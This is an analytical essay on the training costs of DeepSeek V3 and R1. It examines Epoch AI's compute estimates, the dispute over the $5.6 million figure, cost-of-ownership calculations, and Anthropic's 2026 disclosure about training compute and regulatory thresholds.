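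The timing check, which did not involve the batch size, gave seven to eight days. The run actually took 198 hours, or just over eight days. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Erdil used the average length of an answer, whereas a round of generation ends only when the longest answer is finished. At 50 tokens per second, an answer at the original limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. If each of 8,000 rounds had included an answer that long, the run would have taken about two months.

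DeepSeek avoided this by generating 8,192 answers at a time and splitting them into 16 batches for training. The 10,400 steps therefore needed only 650 rounds of generation, and each round had about 18 minutes for generation, scoring and training. Waiting for the longest answers could still have taken much of that time. If every round had contained one answer at the length limit, written at 50 tokens per second, generation would have taken 143 of the 198 hours. The real share was probably lower, because DeepSeek used multi-token prediction to speed up generation, particularly of the longest answers.

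This waiting is a likely reason for the low utilisation. Each round began with an average of only 16 answers per GPU. An answer at the length limit takes about eight times as long as an average one of 4,000 tokens, so much of the hardware has little to do once the average answers are finished. Moving models in and out of GPU memory between phases also takes time. Over the whole run, each GPU processed about 60 to 120 answer tokens per second, compared with about 1,540 tokens per second in V3's pretraining.

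### How later work used the estimate

In November 2025, two months after the disclosure, Erdil's post still gave the $1 million estimate without a correction, and Epoch AI does not appear to have published a revision elsewhere. By then it had relied on the estimate in at least two other pieces.

In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, the data analyst Josh You used Erdil's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion tokens as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1, but warned that the estimate had many uncertainties. The technology site The Decoder repeated the compute figure in *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, writing that R1 was "reportedly trained with about 6e23 FLOP", although Erdil had inferred the figure from a borrowed batch size.

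Josh You argued that RL for reasoning was probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs in compute, partly because two models had already used more than 10²³ FLOP for it. One was R1, but DeepSeek's figures imply that it used far less. The other was Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL took 140,000 H100 hours, almost the same hardware time as R1's. He converted those hours into FLOP by assuming 30 per cent utilisation, but noted that the rate for RL could be different. At R1-Zero's rate, Llama-Nemotron Ultra would also have used only about 10²² FLOP.

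He also suggested that if the frontier was near R1's level and RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with total training compute by 2026. Starting from a FLOP count 50 to 100 times lower would delay that by roughly five to ten months. But companies are limited by their supply of GPUs rather than by FLOP, and Erdil overestimated GPU-hours by only three to five times. That implies a delay of about two or three months, so the error doesn't weaken You's conclusion much.

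Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* uses the $1 million figure to argue that, because RL had produced large gains for very little money, companies could expect much better results by spending a few orders of magnitude more. The true cost was lower, which slightly strengthens the argument because it left more room to increase spending.

Epoch AI's assumptions about RL have since moved closer to what DeepSeek disclosed, although without reference to R1. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed RL utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, mostly measured against the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOPS. R1-Zero's utilisation was about 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of that peak, which fits only the appendix's range.

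## What the $5.6 million covers, and the dispute over it

Most of the public argument in January 2025 was about what the dollar figure meant. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million includes "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure is therefore the cost of renting H800s at $2 per GPU-hour for the run that produced the released model.

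Some critics understated what the $5.6 million covers. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen said that the figure left out post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 GPU-hours for it. During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in the R1 series. The table has no line for training that model, an omission that has received less notice.

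### Four different costs

People used "the cost of DeepSeek" to mean at least four different amounts. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, estimated DeepSeek's annual spending. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated the value of all DeepSeek's servers. It was published on 31 January, the same day as Erdil's second post.

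| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs for the official run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at $2 each |
| Owning and running the 2,048-GPU cluster for four years | about $147 million | Worked example below |
| One year of the company's operations, including research and staff | about $500 million | Lambert |
| All servers | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

The last amount is nearly 300 times the first, but the two don't conflict. DeepSeek shares its GPUs with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and Patel and colleagues write that the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. Counting the cost of all that hardware as V3's would be as misleading as treating $5.6 million as the company's budget.

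The larger amounts are also much less certain. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. They count about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so most of the rest would be H20s. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He took the chip count from SemiAnalysis, and Lambert also cited it, so the three estimates are not independent.

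### Comparing $2 with the cost of ownership

Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $2 per GPU-hour is probably a notional price. A rough calculation can test whether it is fair. Interconnects gives $30,000 as the market price of an H100. If DeepSeek paid the same for each H800, 2,048 of them cost $61 million, 11 times the published cost of the run. Over four years of continuous use, each GPU would run for 35,040 hours.

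The example also assumes that servers and networking add half the price of the GPUs. Patel and colleagues estimate $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating costs, or 59 cents of operating costs per dollar of hardware. The example assumes that the operating estimate covers the same four years.

| Costs included | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| GPU only | $0.86 |
| GPU, server and network | $1.28 |
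| All hardware and operating costs | $2.04 |
| The same, with GPUs idle 20 per cent of the time | $2.55 |

At $2.04 to $2.55 per GPU-hour, the official run would cost $5.7 million to $7.1 million. If the hardware lasted only three years, the hourly cost without idle time would rise from $2.04 to $2.47. Denain and Wu assume a market range of $1.50 to $3.00 in their own estimates, which would put the cost of V3's run between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. DeepSeek's $2 rate is therefore reasonable. For the run to cost $100 million, the rate would have to be about $36 per GPU-hour.

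Patel and colleagues list the cost of owning the hardware among the items missing from the published figure, but a normal rental price already covers the owner's costs for the hours used. The run took about 57 days of the cluster's time, or 4 per cent of a four-year life. The figure leaves out the cost of the other 96 per cent, when DeepSeek could use the cluster for other work.

### How much goes to experiments

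Before a large run, developers usually test ideas on many small models and scale up only those that work. Interconnects describes thousands of such runs, mostly at 1 to 7 billion parameters. Lambert estimates that V3's pretraining experiments took two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported, which would be 5.3 to 10.7 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $21 million at $2 per hour. The 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek disclosed could supply those hours in 108 to 217 days, so experiments on this scale would not require a hidden cluster.

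Lambert's estimate is a judgement based on experience. Better evidence appeared in January 2026, when two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models released about a quarter later, then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

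| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If V3's official run made up a similar share of DeepSeek's research compute, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek released other models in the same period and has published no comparable accounts. Lambert's multiple implies a share of 20 to 33 per cent. That may be too high, although he counted only pretraining experiments.

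The shares are uncertain. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to 12.2 per cent. Z.ai's total includes only fees to outside providers, so its true share is probably lower. Still, all three companies, despite very different budgets, spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs.

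A final training run can get smaller while development gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more in total when experiments are included. OpenAI's research compute budget was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### The claim that the figure was false

The most serious accusation was that DeepSeek had hidden its real resources. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because US export controls prohibited them. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. McKenna (2025), who reported both remarks for Fortune on 27 January in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, quotes no evidence from either of them.

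Wang's number was probably a garbled version of SemiAnalysis's estimate. Patel and colleagues warn that 50,000 Hopper GPUs are "not the same as 50,000 H100". Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay.

Wang's claim was about export controls. We could not infer much about V3's cost from even a correct count of DeepSeek's chips, because a company with 50,000 GPUs can train a model on 2,048 of them. Training on secret H100s would not have changed the GPU-hours much either, since Nvidia's later benchmark on H100s was slightly slower than DeepSeek's published speed.

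Erdil found it implausible that DeepSeek had underreported the cost, and wrote in his second post for Epoch AI that its numbers were "if anything high" for this architecture. Amodei had commercial and political reasons to doubt DeepSeek, but he accepted the $6 million "at face value", with the caveat that the token count could not be verified.

Patel and colleagues also accused DeepSeek of leaving R1's compute out of its January paper because the number would reveal more GPUs than the company's story suggested. In September, DeepSeek reported that it had used 512 H800s, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek had received these chips before the export ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The published number did not reveal the extra GPUs that Patel and colleagues had predicted, but DeepSeek is still the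 only source for it, so it will not convince anyone who thinks the company lies.

### A true figure that people misread

Gavin Baker, who manages the hedge fund Atreides, made a better-founded objection. In posts that McKenna quotes, he called the $6 million price tag for R1 misleading and pointed to DeepSeek's own statement that the figure excludes research. Patel and colleagues wrote "This is wrong" about the $6 million headline and compared it to quoting the price of one component as that of the whole product. They were criticising the headline and did not offer a different number of GPU-hours for the run.

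DeepSeek did state the exclusion directly after the total, and Lambert later added a note to his post acknowledging this. Erdil likewise warned that his numbers "ignore the compute costs of experiments, personnel costs, administrative overhead". He and SemiAnalysis therefore disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because he was checking the cost of the training run while they were estimating what the whole company costs.

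The misreading matters most in comparisons between companies. Many people compared the cost of V3's final training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories. Amodei gave a closer comparison, writing that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". On that basis, Sonnet cost perhaps four to eight times as much as V3's final run, far less than the hundreds of times implied by a comparison with budgets in the billions.

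### What it takes to build such a model

Lambert went further than Baker's complaint about the headline, calling the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost" because DeepSeek could not have built V3 without spare compute for experiments at scale. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to develop the post-training method for one release, Tülu 3. Baker similarly argued that a $6 million run can produce a model of R1's quality only if the lab has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

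This is right for a company starting from nothing, but a follower can skip much of the research. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek published V3's architecture in detail, so others can use MLA without repeating the months of work that Patel and colleagues say it took to develop. They would still need the training data and code, which DeepSeek did not release in full. Lambert thought the published cost would be true at face value for someone who had both.

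Baker also doubted that DeepSeek could have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. If he was right, other companies had paid for part of its development. *Scientific American* reports that DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web data would include some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but thought replications by other labs showed that its method probably did not need them.

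### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

According to Interconnects, Meta's largest model, Llama 3 405B, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, 11.6 times as many as V3's pretraining. Most of that gap comes from Llama's dense design, which needs 9.8 times as much arithmetic per token as V3.

Erdil noted that V3 outperformed the smaller Llama 3 70B with about half the compute. He attributed this to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. In his second post for Epoch AI, he still estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency.

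Amodei put numbers on the same idea, guessing that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold per year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He also judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet, and that the gap was worth about a factor of two in training cost. A model like V3 should then cost about eight times less than Sonnet to match the trend, and Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

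The result depends on two uncertain numbers, Sonnet's cost and the annual rate of progress. V3 would be eight times cheaper if Sonnet cost $45 million and 5.4 times cheaper if it cost $30 million. The annual rate matters even more. In 2020, Amodei's team published an estimate of 1.68-fold per year, counting algorithms alone. At that rate, the expected saving after a year would be only 3.4-fold, including the factor of two for quality, and V3 would be ahead of the trend at either price. Amodei had reasons to think progress had sped up, but he also had an interest in playing down a competitor.

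Still, Amodei and Erdil reached similar conclusions from different models. Amodei thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, which is near Erdil's figure of six months. Part of the surprise in January probably came from the comparison people had available, because Meta had published the GPU-hours for its dense models while Anthropic had kept Sonnet's cost private.

R1's low price relative to o1 is poor evidence about the cost of training. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Erdil attributed most of this 27-fold gap to OpenAI's profit margins, and Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost.

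### The same mistake with R1

In January, people often gave V3's cost as R1's. McKenna, for example, wrote that DeepSeek said it had made R1 for under $6 million. After the September disclosure, the opposite error appeared. Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) opened with the statement that R1 "cost only $294,000 to train".

The $294,000 covers only turning V3's base model into R1. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to about $5.87 million, 20 times as much, which still excludes the research behind both models. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* mentions the roughly $6 million for the base model, but presents the $294,000 as a rebuttal to Amodei's forecast that training a new model could one day cost $100 billion. That forecast was about entire future models, so the cost of one late stage of R1's training is almost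 no evidence for or against it.

Cost claims about DeepSeek's newer models need the same care. TechInsights' *DeepSeek V4* (2026) says V4 achieves GPT-5-class performance "at a fraction of the cost". This could mean the price customers pay, the cost of the final training run or the cost of all development, which differed widely for V3.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

Sceptics suspected that DeepSeek's published number was too low. Anthropic has since said that public estimates of its Claude models' training compute have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 4 December). It also said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

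A similar correction came earlier, in a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025. In it, a writer reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Erdil's FLOP estimate for R1 was also far too high, so outside estimates have been too high for at least two companies.

Anthropic's statement is less informative than DeepSeek's table. It gives an upper limit for most models, without the GPU-hours or token counts needed for a check like Erdil's. The limit is also high, at 27 times V3's pretraining compute. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

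The disclosure matters for regulation because some laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. V3's pretraining, at 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below both thresholds. McCandlish also argued that regulators should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a single run.
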